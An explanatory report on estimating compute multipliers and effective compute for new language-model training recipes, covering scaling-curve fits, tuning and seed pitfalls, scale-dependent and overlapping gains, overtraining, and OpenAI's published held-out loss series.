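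The formula gives the multiplier at one compute budget. If the new recipe's curve has the same E and α as the baseline's but a smaller A, the multiplier is the same at every budget. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) reports a case close to this. The researchers fitted curves without a floor for three optimizers and found an exponent of about 0.05 for each. At a loss of 2.635, the optimizer Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than AdamW, the usual baseline, and their modified version of Muon needed 2.01 times less. If the exponents differ, the multiplier grows or shrinks with scale, so a single number can't describe the new recipe.

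### Three ways to invert the baseline curve

Microsoft AI uses the fitted curve directly. It writes the baseline curve as f(C), finds the cost at which f equals the new recipe's loss L′, and divides by the new recipe's cost C′:

efficiency gain = f⁻¹(L′) / C′

A run's compute multiplier is the FLOP the baseline would need to match the run's performance, according to the fitted curve, divided by the FLOP the run used. The baseline's own runs scatter around the curve, so their multipliers aren't all exactly 1. This scatter gives a rough idea of the fitting error. If a baseline run comes out at 1.05, a candidate's 1.04 is weak evidence of an improvement.

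A researcher can join the baseline's measured points with straight lines instead of fitting an equation. The estimated multiplier then depends heavily on whether the horizontal axis is compute or the logarithm of compute. The table shows both for the example above, where the true multiplier is 2.04. The new recipe uses 1 unit of compute, and the baseline has one run at 1 unit and a second at either 3 or 10.

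| Method | Second baseline run at 3 units | Second baseline run at 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in compute | 2.3x | 3.9x |
| Straight line in log compute | 2.05x | 2.10x |
| Power law with the correct E and α | 2.04x | 2.04x |

The loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly as compute increases, so a straight line between two measured points lies above the true curve. The line reaches the new recipe's loss at a higher compute budget than the true curve does, which makes the multiplier too large. The true curve is much straighter on a logarithmic axis. Karypis and colleagues therefore interpolated in log compute, since some of their models differed in training compute by a factor of ten or more. *Hyperparameter Transfer* describes interpolating with both loss and compute on logarithmic axes.

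Karypis and colleagues took their general approach from *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026), which they say used straight lines in ordinary compute. They consider the resulting error small there because the earlier ladder had nine sizes and its adjacent budgets differed by factors of only about 2 to 7. The error may be larger than they suggest. On the curve in the example, a threefold gap would turn a true multiplier of 1.4 into about 1.6 if the new run used the lower budget.

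The new recipe's largest run may reach a lower loss than any baseline run. Karypis and colleagues handled this case by extending the last straight segment of the baseline curve. The true curve flattens slightly even on a log-compute axis, so the extended line reaches the new recipe's loss at too little compute, and the multiplier is probably a little low. For this reason, they describe their estimate for the largest model as conservative.

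Karypis and colleagues also compared their interpolation method with Microsoft AI's fitted power law. For the largest model, interpolation gave a compute multiplier of 1.034 and the power law gave 1.031, and the two methods differed by at most 0.009 at any size. But the power law result depended heavily on E. Setting E to 0.3 gave 0.982 for the largest model, which would mean that the new recipe was worse, even though its measured loss was lower. Setting E to 1.0 gave 1.118. The result was this sensitive because the fitted curves could miss the measured points by as much as the gap between the recipes. Karypis and colleagues reasonably treated interpolation as their main result and the power law as a check. This problem would matter less to a developer with more baseline runs or a much larger gain to measure.

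In *SNOO*, Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate curve to each recipe. They read the new recipe's loss from its own curve, then used the baseline's curve to calculate how much compute the baseline would need to reach that loss. Fitting a second curve smooths out random variation in the new runs but adds its own errors. It also lets the two recipes have different values of E, even though they predict the same text. In their open experiment, each curve had three unknowns and only four data points, and they warn about high variance and overfitting. If the new recipe's loss fell below the baseline's fitted floor, the formula would have no solution.

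### Multipliers from open ladders

Karypis and colleagues tested LeRoPE, a small change to rotary positional encoding (RoPE). Most current models use RoPE, which marks each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers at fixed rates. LeRoPE lets training adjust those rates, which adds only 32 parameters to each model. The team trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter from C4, a public collection of web text. The compute multiplier was about 1.07 for the smallest model and 1.034 for the largest.

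Ferbach and colleagues changed the optimizer. AdamW keeps a running average of recent updates, called momentum, and normally gives it a fixed memory. Their version, ADANA, lengthens the memory as training goes on. They trained models from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, also with 20 tokens per parameter. For each optimizer, they searched for good learning rates on the smaller models and fitted a rule to predict them for the largest. ADANA's multiplier over tuned AdamW reached about 1.4. The whole project used the equivalent of about 22 years on one H100 graphics processor. The main experiments all used batches of about 65,000 tokens, whereas Microsoft AI used 134 million in its main run, and Ferbach and colleagues have only preliminary evidence for larger batches.

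SNOO also changes the optimizer. It lets AdamW make several ordinary updates, treats the total movement as one large step, and applies momentum to that step. On models from 125 million to 1 billion parameters, the multiplier over AdamW rose from 1.4 to 1.69. Kallusky and colleagues then repeated the comparison in what they describe as a real production setting, with 2,048 H100 processors and training runs of up to 10²³ FLOP, and report gains of 1.5x to 2.5x. Most of the team worked at Meta, so this is some of the better public evidence of how a large developer measures a multiplier. But the larger experiment is harder to compare with the smaller one because it measured loss on modified versions of three benchmarks instead of on ordinary web text.

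Huang and colleagues tested latent feedback, in which the model's internal state after one token becomes part of the input for the next. Training this way takes about 1.20 to 1.27 times as much compute per token as training a plain Transformer, the standard language-model design. They compared it with a plain Transformer that used the same compute for more passes through the data. At a budget of two Transformer passes, latent feedback needed 8 percent more compute to match the plain model when there were 12.5 distinct tokens per parameter. With 400 distinct tokens per parameter, the plain model needed up to 1.91 times as much compute to match latent feedback.

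The 1.91 figure applies only when both models have the same number of parameters. Huang and colleagues calculated that a somewhat larger plain Transformer, trained with the same compute and the same distinct data, would have had a loss 0.006 to 0.012 lower than latent feedback in every setting they used for the fit. Effective compute is normally measured against a baseline at its best model size, and by that standard latent feedback had no advantage in these experiments. It could still be useful to a developer that needs a small model for cheap deployment and is willing to spend more on training it.

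| Source | Change and baseline | Model sizes | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karypis and colleagues | Learned rotation rates vs fixed ones | 52 million to 2.5 billion | About 1.07 at the smallest size, 1.034 at the largest |
| Ferbach and colleagues | ADANA vs AdamW | 45 million to 2.6 billion | Up to about 1.4 |
| Kallusky and colleagues, open test | SNOO vs AdamW | 125 million to 1 billion | 1.4 to 1.69 |
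| Kallusky and colleagues, production test | SNOO vs AdamW | Runs up to 10²³ FLOP | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Latent feedback vs a plain Transformer of the same size | 60 to 778 million | From below 1 to 1.91 |

Percentage savings can make these results look more alike than they are, because the two groups calculate them differently. Ferbach and colleagues call a multiplier of 1.4 a 40 percent saving, because the baseline needs 40 percent more compute than the new recipe. Huang and colleagues call a multiplier of 1.91 a 48 percent saving, because the new recipe needs 48 percent less compute than the baseline. Calculated the second way, a multiplier of 1.4 would be a 29 percent saving.

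### What makes a comparison unfair

An undertuned baseline can account for most of an apparent compute gain. Xin examined a proposed improvement to Muon that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. When both recipes used the same settings, the modified one appeared to have a compute multiplier of 1.52. Xin then tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each recipe, and the multiplier fell to 1.03. The shared weight decay was too high for both recipes but hurt the baseline more.

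These models had only 1.9 million active parameters, so the result doesn't show that larger published gains are mostly errors. The advantage that remained after tuning was also somewhat larger in Xin's bigger models. But tuning once at a small size and reusing the settings would not have been enough, because the best settings changed as the models grew. When Xin predicted the largest model's settings from those of the two smaller ones, using the predicted settings raised the loss by 0.0014 to 0.0020 bits per byte (the loss in base-2 units, for each byte of text), compared with a total tuned advantage of 0.0026 at the smallest size.

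The open SNOO experiment gives the new method some advantage from extra tuning. Kallusky and colleagues tried a wide range of learning rates for AdamW, then used one near-optimal value at every size and kept its other settings fixed. For SNOO, they searched over 27 combinations of its three additional settings at each size. Their production experiment was fairer because they tuned both methods extensively and separately. When Ferbach and colleagues compared ADANA with other optimizers, they tuned AdamW carefully but set AdEMAMix to imitate ADANA's schedule without tuning it. Their evidence that ADANA beats AdamW is therefore stronger than their evidence that it beats AdEMAMix.

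Comparing losses before the learning rate has decayed can be just as misleading. Updates are normally much smaller at the end of training than earlier. Large updates make quick progress but keep moving the parameters away from good values. As the updates shrink, the parameters settle and the loss can fall sharply. A recipe whose learning rate is lower halfway through training may look better at that point but have no advantage at the end.

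One critic of published multipliers pointed to a figure in the paper on OLMo 2, a family of open language models. One set of runs appeared to have a large compute multiplier over another before the learning rate decayed, but the advantage was gone afterward. The critic admitted that this was something of a toy case, where nobody would have expected a gain, but complained that papers still use unfinished runs to argue for multipliers. Wang and colleagues compare models only after the learning-rate schedule is complete, because rankings can reverse while the learning rate is falling.

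For the same reason, a developer can't take a whole baseline curve from the intermediate losses of one long run. A model halfway through its schedule will usually have a higher loss than one whose schedule ended there. Training a separate model for every budget would work but waste a lot of compute. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses less compute by keeping the learning rate steady in one main run, saving copies at several points, and training each copy briefly with a falling learning rate. Each copy then provides the loss from a completed schedule at its own compute budget. Huang and colleagues also use branches like these.

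An unfinished schedule can also make a new recipe look worse than it is. In one run of a model with 300 million parameters, SNOO reached AdamW's final loss after 78 percent of the training steps, which Kallusky and colleagues describe as a 1.28x speedup. This compares AdamW's loss at the end of its schedule with SNOO's loss partway through its own. A SNOO run scheduled to end at the 78 percent mark would probably have had a lower loss there, so 1.28x is likely an underestimate for that model.

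Random variation matters most for small gains. Two runs of the same recipe will differ slightly if they use different seeds, the numbers that determine the initial random parameters and the order of the data. Karypis and colleagues repeated their 217-million-parameter comparison of LeRoPE and RoPE with three seeds and found an average gap of 0.0066. The standard deviation within each recipe was between 0.001 and 0.002, or roughly 1 to 1.5 percent in compute, and the worst LeRoPE run was better than the best RoPE run. That is good evidence of a real improvement at this size. At 2.5 billion parameters, they had one run per recipe and a gap of only about 0.003. They argue that variation shrinks as models grow, and their tests at 608 million parameters support this, but they could not check it for the largest model.

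Giving both recipes the same seed makes the comparison more precise, because much of the random variation then affects both in the same way. A statistical interval also helps. *Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* gives a range of 1.94 to 2.11 around its multiplier of 2.01, calculated by repeatedly resampling the points on the fitted curve and refitting it. The interval shows how much the multiplier depends on particular runs, but it would not reveal a baseline that was badly tuned throughout.

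Small errors can also accumulate across many decisions. Microsoft AI adds each accepted change to the baseline, trains a new ladder and tests the next idea against the new ladder. This avoids counting overlapping improvements twice. But a team that keeps the changes with the best results will tend to keep some whose results were lucky. If it accepted ten changes and overstated each multiplier by 3 percent, the product would be about 34 percent too high. Retraining the original baseline alongside the final recipe would catch much of this error.

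A recipe can use fewer operations and still take longer to train, because some designs leave more of the hardware idle. Microsoft AI calculates efficiency gain both in FLOP and in training time. Its MAI-Thinking-1 model is a mixture-of-experts network that alternates expert layers with ordinary ones. When the company tested a design with experts in every layer, including one expert shared by all tokens, the efficiency gain was 1.03 in FLOP but 0.82 in time. This design needed slightly fewer operations but about 22 percent more time to reach the same loss, and Microsoft AI kept the alternating layers.

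Microsoft AI still uses FLOP for most comparisons. Engineers have often spent years making established designs run quickly, so a comparison by time can penalise a new design whose software nobody has optimised yet. Counting FLOP shows how the designs would compare if both ran equally well on the hardware. That suits measuring effective compute, but a developer deciding what to train next month also has to consider how long training takes.

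## Carrying small-run results to a frontier training run

A scaling ladder gives a compute multiplier for the budgets in the ladder. To calculate the effective compute of a frontier model, a developer needs the multiplier at a budget that may be thousands of times larger. The simplest approach is to assume the multiplier stays the same. If a new recipe has a multiplier of 3 in runs of up to 10²² FLOP, a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

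Some gains hold up over such a range, but others grow, shrink or disappear. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "things which can help at smaller scales can actually hurt at larger scales". He gave this as one reason developers have to keep training large models. A team that improves its methods only in small runs may end up with a recipe that doesn't scale.

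### Multipliers that change with compute

If the old recipe reaches a given loss with C FLOP and the new one reaches it with C/f(C), the multiplier is f(C). The gain is scale-independent if f is constant and scale-dependent if f varies with C.

Suppose both recipes follow power laws with the same irreducible loss. They perform equally well when

A_old · C^(−α_old) = A_new · (C / f)^(−α_new)

Solving for f gives

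f(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_new) · C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

With equal exponents, C drops out. If the new recipe has the larger exponent, its advantage keeps growing as compute increases.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured such a difference between the Transformer and the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. They trained both on C4 at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the formula above, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's multiplier. The measured multiplier was 7.9x at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29x at a reducible loss of 2.5. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer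 appeared, it reaches about 77x.

They also trained an older style of Transformer, with four later changes reversed: the activation function, the normalisation, the positional encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, and they treat the benefit of the four changes as independent of scale. That is reasonable over the range they tested. But if the 0.004 difference in exponent is real, the multiplier for these changes grows by about 10 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. Between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁶ FLOP, it would rise by a factor of 2 to 3.

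These results could explain why experiments on small models account for so little of the estimated past progress. Ho and colleagues had estimated, from published results for more than 200 language models, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given loss about 22,000-fold in roughly a decade. In their smallest models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100x, even after adding other researchers' estimates for data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical large budget in 2023, they account for 3,360x. The Transformer contributes 352x, the Chinchilla split between parameters and data 3.7x, and everything else 2.6x. Most of the apparent progress would then come from using the first two discoveries at ever larger scale.

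The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual formula, so the result extrapolates compute by a factor of more than 60,000. Even with the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485x if the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller and 35,860x if it were 25 percent larger. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930x. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published work on how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might come closer to the Transformer.

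The choice of baseline can determine whether a developer measures any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a company that trains larger mixture-of-experts Transformers every year and discovers nothing new. Its multiplier would grow by about 63 percent a year against an LSTM, but against an ordinary Transformer it would stay at 2x, the constant value they assume for mixture-of-experts. A developer that kept a baseline as distant as the LSTM for years could therefore record algorithmic progress just by spending more on training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes the related point that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from scaling up a handful of changes, which earlier estimates mostly did not account for.

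A gain can depend on scale even when the architecture stays the same. One example is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute between parameters and data to the Chinchilla split. For each compute budget, Ho and colleagues found the lowest loss under the Kaplan law, then the compute needed to reach that loss under the Chinchilla law. The switch was worth 1.75x the compute at the scale of GPT-2 and 4x at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022. The Kaplan rule puts most of any additional compute into a larger model, so its split gets worse as the budget grows.

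Gundlach and colleagues' formula for this switch gives a gain of roughly 25x at PaLM's budget of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula assumes that anyone following the Kaplan rule would have trained a model with 2.3 trillion parameters on less than 200 billion tokens. PaLM was actually trained on roughly 780 billion tokens, or about 1.44 per parameter. With PaLM's real split, the same loss equation gives a gain of about 3.6x, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate. The 25x gain is measured against a model that nobody trained, so a baseline recipe needs a realistic rule for how developers would have scaled it up.

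As compute grows, the benefits of some improvements may also shrink while those of others increase. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites a study in which filtering the training data helps at low compute but eventually becomes worse than not filtering. It also cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts networks grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20x at only 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ too much to give a usable multiplier, but both cast doubt on the constant 2x that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

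More recent experiments have found that some Transformers' advantage over others grows with compute. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested a model that becomes deeper during training. Partway through a run, they copied its middle layers and trained the copies as new layers. The growing model's multiplier over a plain Transformer rose from 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.55 at 10²⁰. A plain Transformer that was deeper from the start had a nearly constant multiplier of about 1.08. The researchers project from a second set of ladders that the growing model's advantage would reach 2.7x at 10²⁵ FLOP.

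Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately. Another of their designs only rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier signal. Its multiplier also grew with compute, from 1.12 to 1.25. When they gave it the plain Transformer's settings instead of its own, the improvement in the exponent disappeared. Poor tuning can therefore hide a gain that grows with scale, as well as create a false one.

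### Extrapolating from two budgets

Suppose a developer tests a change at two budgets, finds a compute multiplier of 2.0x at 10²¹ FLOP and 1.5x at 10²³, and plans a final run of 10²⁶. If the trend is a straight line on logarithmic axes, the multiplier shrinks to 0.75 of its value over the two powers of ten between the tests, or to about 0.866 of its value for each one. Over the three powers of ten from the second test to the final run, it would fall to 1.5 × 0.866³, or about 0.97. The change would then waste a little compute in the final run, even though it helped in both tests.

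| Measured at 10²¹ FLOP | Measured at 10²³ FLOP | Extrapolated to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0x | 1.5x | 0.97x |
| 1.5x | 2.0x | 3.1x |

If the two measurements are reversed, the multiplier reaches about 3.1x. The measurements average 1.75x in both cases, and a developer that used this average for the final run would be far off.

Extrapolation also magnifies measurement errors. If the second measurement in the first row should have been 1.6x instead of 1.5x, the predicted multiplier at 10²⁶ would be 1.15x, a modest gain instead of a slight loss, so a 7 percent error in the measurement becomes an error of about 18 percent in the prediction. The straight line is also an assumption, since a shrinking gain might level off above 1x instead of turning into a loss. Testing at more compute budgets would help, especially if the largest is close to that of the final run. One person without inside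 knowledge guesses that frontier developers usually test new methods within a factor of 100 of the final run's compute.

Researchers can often discover a useful change with far less compute than a frontier training run takes. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the compute in the original paper's experiments. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about 80,000 times as much. About half of the innovations used no more compute than training GPT-2 did. Nine used almost none, in many cases because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and needed no full training run to confirm the result. Among the others, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year.

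Barnett counted the published experiments, so his totals leave out failed attempts. They often also leave out later tests at larger scale, which he notes may take much more compute than the original work. His figures are therefore better evidence of how much compute it takes to find a promising change than of how much it takes to measure the change's value at the frontier. A team with a small compute budget could discover an important architecture and still be unable to tell whether it would multiply effective compute by 1.5 or by 15 in a frontier run.

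### Why separate gains do not multiply

A new recipe usually combines many changes. Suppose a team finds ten, each with a multiplier of 1.2 when tested alone. Their product is 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2x, but a joint test of all ten against the original recipe might show only 4x. For a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP, using the product instead of the joint result would raise the estimate of effective compute from 4 × 10²⁶ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

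For example, two of the ten changes might each make training stable at a higher learning rate. Once the team has adopted one and raised the learning rate, the other adds less. Changes can also interfere with each other. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the optimizer Adam helps Transformers, while most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

In their own small models, Gundlach and colleagues tested the four changes that separate the modern Transformer from the older one. The gains measured separately multiply to 3.55x, but the four changes together gave 1.33x. With the move from the LSTM included, the product of the separate gains was 21.7x and the joint gain was 7.9x. These joint figures come from fitted scaling curves. Individual training curves give joint gains of 2.7x for the four changes and 5.9x for the whole move from the LSTM. There is fairly good evidence that the gains overlap,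 but the size of the overlap depends on which curves one uses.

Tests of a single change can also exaggerate its effect. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer and removed one improvement at a time. The rest of the model still had settings that suited the removed part, so performance could fall by more than that part had originally added. They compare this to putting a very old engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in its original car.

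Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested whether the gains from better data and better model recipes overlap. They trained models on different combinations of public recipes and text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data alone gave a multiplier of 12.0, and better model recipes alone gave 3.7. Multiplying these gives about 44x, but changing both together gave only about 15x over the six years, or 1.57x a year.

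Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. A sum of one effect for the data and one for the model recipe explained 88 percent of the variation in their grid of benchmark scores. Both findings can be true, because the effects on scores can be nearly additive even when the combined compute multiplier is well below the product of the separate ones. The benchmarks were also noisy, and the models were small. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for larger models, which have more capacity to learn from mixed material.

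A developer can account for overlap with a combined ladder, training the complete old and new recipes at the same series of budgets. Microsoft AI deals with overlap along the way by adding each accepted change to the baseline. A final combined ladder checks the accumulated total and can also reveal whether the gains change with scale, even if the effect is too small to see in any single test. If each of the ten gains fell from 1.2x in the small runs to 1.15x in the final run, their product would fall from 6.2x to 4.0x even without overlap.

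### What an accurate loss forecast confirms

Developers can test their extrapolations by predicting the loss of a large run before it finishes. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a scaling law with an irreducible loss term to models trained the same way as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Shortly after the final run began, and without using any of its partial results, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on a private codebase outside the training data, and it reported that the prediction was highly accurate. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its pass rate on a subset of HumanEval, a collection of programming problems.

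Chen and colleagues published a newer forecast that extrapolated over a much smaller range of compute. They fitted their growing model's losses up to about 10²⁰ FLOP, then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters using eight times the largest compute in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than they had predicted. If the curve were as steep as the one Karypis and colleagues fitted for their largest model, lowering the loss by 0.03 would take roughly a third more compute.

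Published forecasts probably make the method look more reliable than it is, because companies have little reason to publish the ones that failed. In the same interview, Patel suggested that for every smooth curve in a release paper there are many runs that went flat, and Douglas agreed.

A perfect forecast shows only that the developer has the right curve for the new recipe. The compute multiplier also depends on the old recipe's curve, and nobody has trained a model with the old recipe at full scale. Two fits of that curve can agree closely within the ladder and still imply very different multipliers. In the table's example, the ladder covers a hundredfold range of compute, and the final run uses 10,000 times as much compute as the ladder's largest model. The new recipe's final loss is 2.080, exactly as the developer predicted.

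| | First baseline fit | Second baseline fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.600 | 1.733 |
| Exponent α | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Loss at the bottom of the ladder | 2.607 | 2.612 |
| Loss at the top of the ladder | 2.400 | 2.400 |
| Predicted loss of the old recipe at the final budget | 2.105 | 2.117 |
| Compute multiplier of the new recipe | 2.7x | 5.4x |

Within the ladder, the two fits never differ by more than 0.005, which is about the size of the errors in the open experiments. At the final budget they differ by only 0.012, but the curve is so flat there that this difference doubles the multiplier. The forecast for the new recipe was correct in both cases, so it can't help the developer choose between the fits.

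Only larger runs with the old recipe can settle this. In the example, one baseline run at a tenth of the final compute would add 10 percent to the cost and let the extrapolation start from 1,000 times more compute. A developer may already have a useful data point in its previous flagship model, which was trained in a large run with an older recipe. It can add that model's loss to the baseline curve if it still has the model and can test it on the same held-out text.

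A comparison with an old model is less informative when the training data or the tests differ. Chen and colleagues' 7.4-billion-parameter model matched the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on CORE, a set of benchmark tasks, with roughly 20 times less compute. They estimate an advantage of only 1.8x over a plain Transformer trained on the same data. Much of the 20x presumably reflects better data and other improvements since 2020, and they describe that figure as indicative. The 1.8x also comes from two fitted curves, because the plain Transformer's ladder stopped at about 10²⁰ FLOP.

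### Two counts for an overtrained model

Even if the multiplier is correct at full scale, the total effective compute can still be uncertain if the final model is overtrained. In that case, counting by physical compute and counting by performance, the two methods in the dispute over Anthropic's 4x trigger, give different totals.

Consider a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Assume that its recipe follows the loss equation in the Chinchilla paper:

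L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The predicted loss is 1.949. With a better split between parameters and data, the same recipe could reach that loss with about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or half the compute. If the recipe has a multiplier of 3 over the baseline in compute-optimal runs, the two counts are as follows.

| Method | Calculation | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute times multiplier | 7.2 × 10²³ × 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
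| Matching performance with a compute-optimal baseline | 3.6 × 10²³ × 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The exact numbers are only illustrative. At this budget, the equation's optimum is near 95 tokens per parameter, well above the usual rule of 20. But the gap between the two counts widens as developers overtrain more. According to Patel and Han, frontier models have up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. At 100 times the recommended ratio, a model trained with the same compute would have a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data. By the same equation, the second count would then be about a fifth of the first.

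The first count is roughly how much compute an equally overtrained baseline would need. It is useful to a developer that wants a small, cheap model and would have overtrained the old recipe too. The second is better suited to a safety trigger because it tracks the model's performance.

Overtraining can also change the multiplier. In a compute-optimal run, the equation puts about 45 percent of the reducible loss down to the limited number of parameters and 55 percent down to the limited amount of data. In the overtrained 8-billion-parameter model, the shares are about 68 and 32 percent. Overtraining therefore leaves less to gain from changes that help a model learn more from each token, and more to gain from changes that make better use of each parameter. Microsoft AI faces this problem because it overtrains its main models but not most of its test models. A developer can reduce the error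 by training both ladders with about as many tokens per parameter as the final model, though this makes each run less efficient.

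## Held-out loss as the measure of progress

Every calculation so far starts from a loss measured on held-out text. Developers like this measure because it is precise and works for models of any size. It is precise because it averages over millions of token predictions. Benchmarks have far fewer questions, and on one with 500, a model that gets half right has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Benchmarks also stop being useful when models score near zero or near 100 percent. A model with 60 million parameters can't solve competition mathematics whether it is trained with the old recipe or the new one, but its loss will still show which recipe makes it better at predicting text.

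Held-out loss can fall without the model becoming better at the work people want from it. The loss also depends on which text the developer holds out and how the tokenizer splits that text. In November 2026 OpenAI published losses for its models going back four years, which gave outsiders an unusual chance to see how much these problems matter.

### OpenAI's series

The figures appeared on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post for OpenAI by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The post charts the log-perplexity (another name for held-out loss) of the company's base models, which have gone through pre-training only. The test text is a fixed snapshot of company code, according to the Hindustan Times. Pachocki chose that text because OpenAI relies most on the results from it to judge its progress in pre-training.

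GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. A model would have a loss of 0.99 if it gave every correct token a probability of 37 percent, 0.91 if it gave 40 percent, and 0.76 if it gave 47 percent. These losses on code are much lower than the ones researchers report for web text because code is more predictable. A variable that appeared two lines earlier is likely to appear again, and an open bracket has to close.

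Pachocki gives few other numbers in words, but commentators have described more of the chart. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), describes it in the most detail. Microsoft added another point of comparison by testing its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | OpenAI |
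| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5 | Similar to GPT-5.5 | thezvi, from the chart |
| GPT-5.2 | Close to GPT-4 | thezvi, from the chart |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Roughly 0.82 | Microsoft's comparison, quoted by thezvi |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | OpenAI |
| Unreleased internal model | Below GPT-6.2 Astra | thezvi, from the chart |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits a line with one bend to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

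The chart looks more like rapid progress, a long pause and a second burst than like a slow trend that suddenly steepened. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in about a year at most. At 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. The loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation that fits this pattern. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that once OpenAI had solved its problems with large runs, it could apply all of that research together and use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but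 considers it the leading explanation.

In a footnote, OpenAI similarly attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and less to automation, though it adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. If much of the fall was catching up, the rate of 0.156 a year is a poor predictor of future progress. At that rate, OpenAI would take about five or six months to go from 0.76 to the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further new capabilities.

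### Why the series does not give effective compute

OpenAI did not publish the models' training compute, their recipes or a baseline scaling curve for the same code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the disclosure "great and rare transparency" but wanted to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without a baseline curve, the series shows which base model predicts the code better but not how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement.

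The chart also can't show whether OpenAI became more efficient during the flat period. If GPT-5.2's base model had reached GPT-4's loss with a tenth of the compute, its recipe would have had a multiplier of 10, but the chart would look the same. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. That may be true of the models' capabilities, but the chart can't rule out large savings in pre-training compute.

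Even a reader willing to assume a baseline curve would get very different answers depending on its floor. Suppose the exponent α is 0.05 and the irreducible loss E is 0.5. The reducible loss then falls from 0.41 for GPT-4 to 0.26 for the model at 0.76, and the increase in effective compute is

(0.41 / 0.26)^(1/0.05) = 1.577²⁰ ≈ 9,000

If E is 0.3, the reducible loss falls from 0.61 to 0.46, and the same formula gives about 280. The table adds other values. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of OpenAI's progress.

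| Assumed irreducible loss | Increase if α = 0.05 | Increase if α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37x | 6x |
| 0.3 | 280x | 17x |
| 0.5 | 9,000x | 95x |
| 0.6 | 560,000x | 750x |

Some of these combinations are hard to believe. GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4's loss in late 2025, so nearly all of the fall to 0.76 happened within about a year. A 9,000-fold increase in effective compute in that time would be extraordinary, even for a company that was catching up. The loss on this code may fall faster with compute than an exponent of 0.05 implies, or the floor may be lower than 0.5. OpenAI may also have changed its training data in a way that especially helped with this kind of code.

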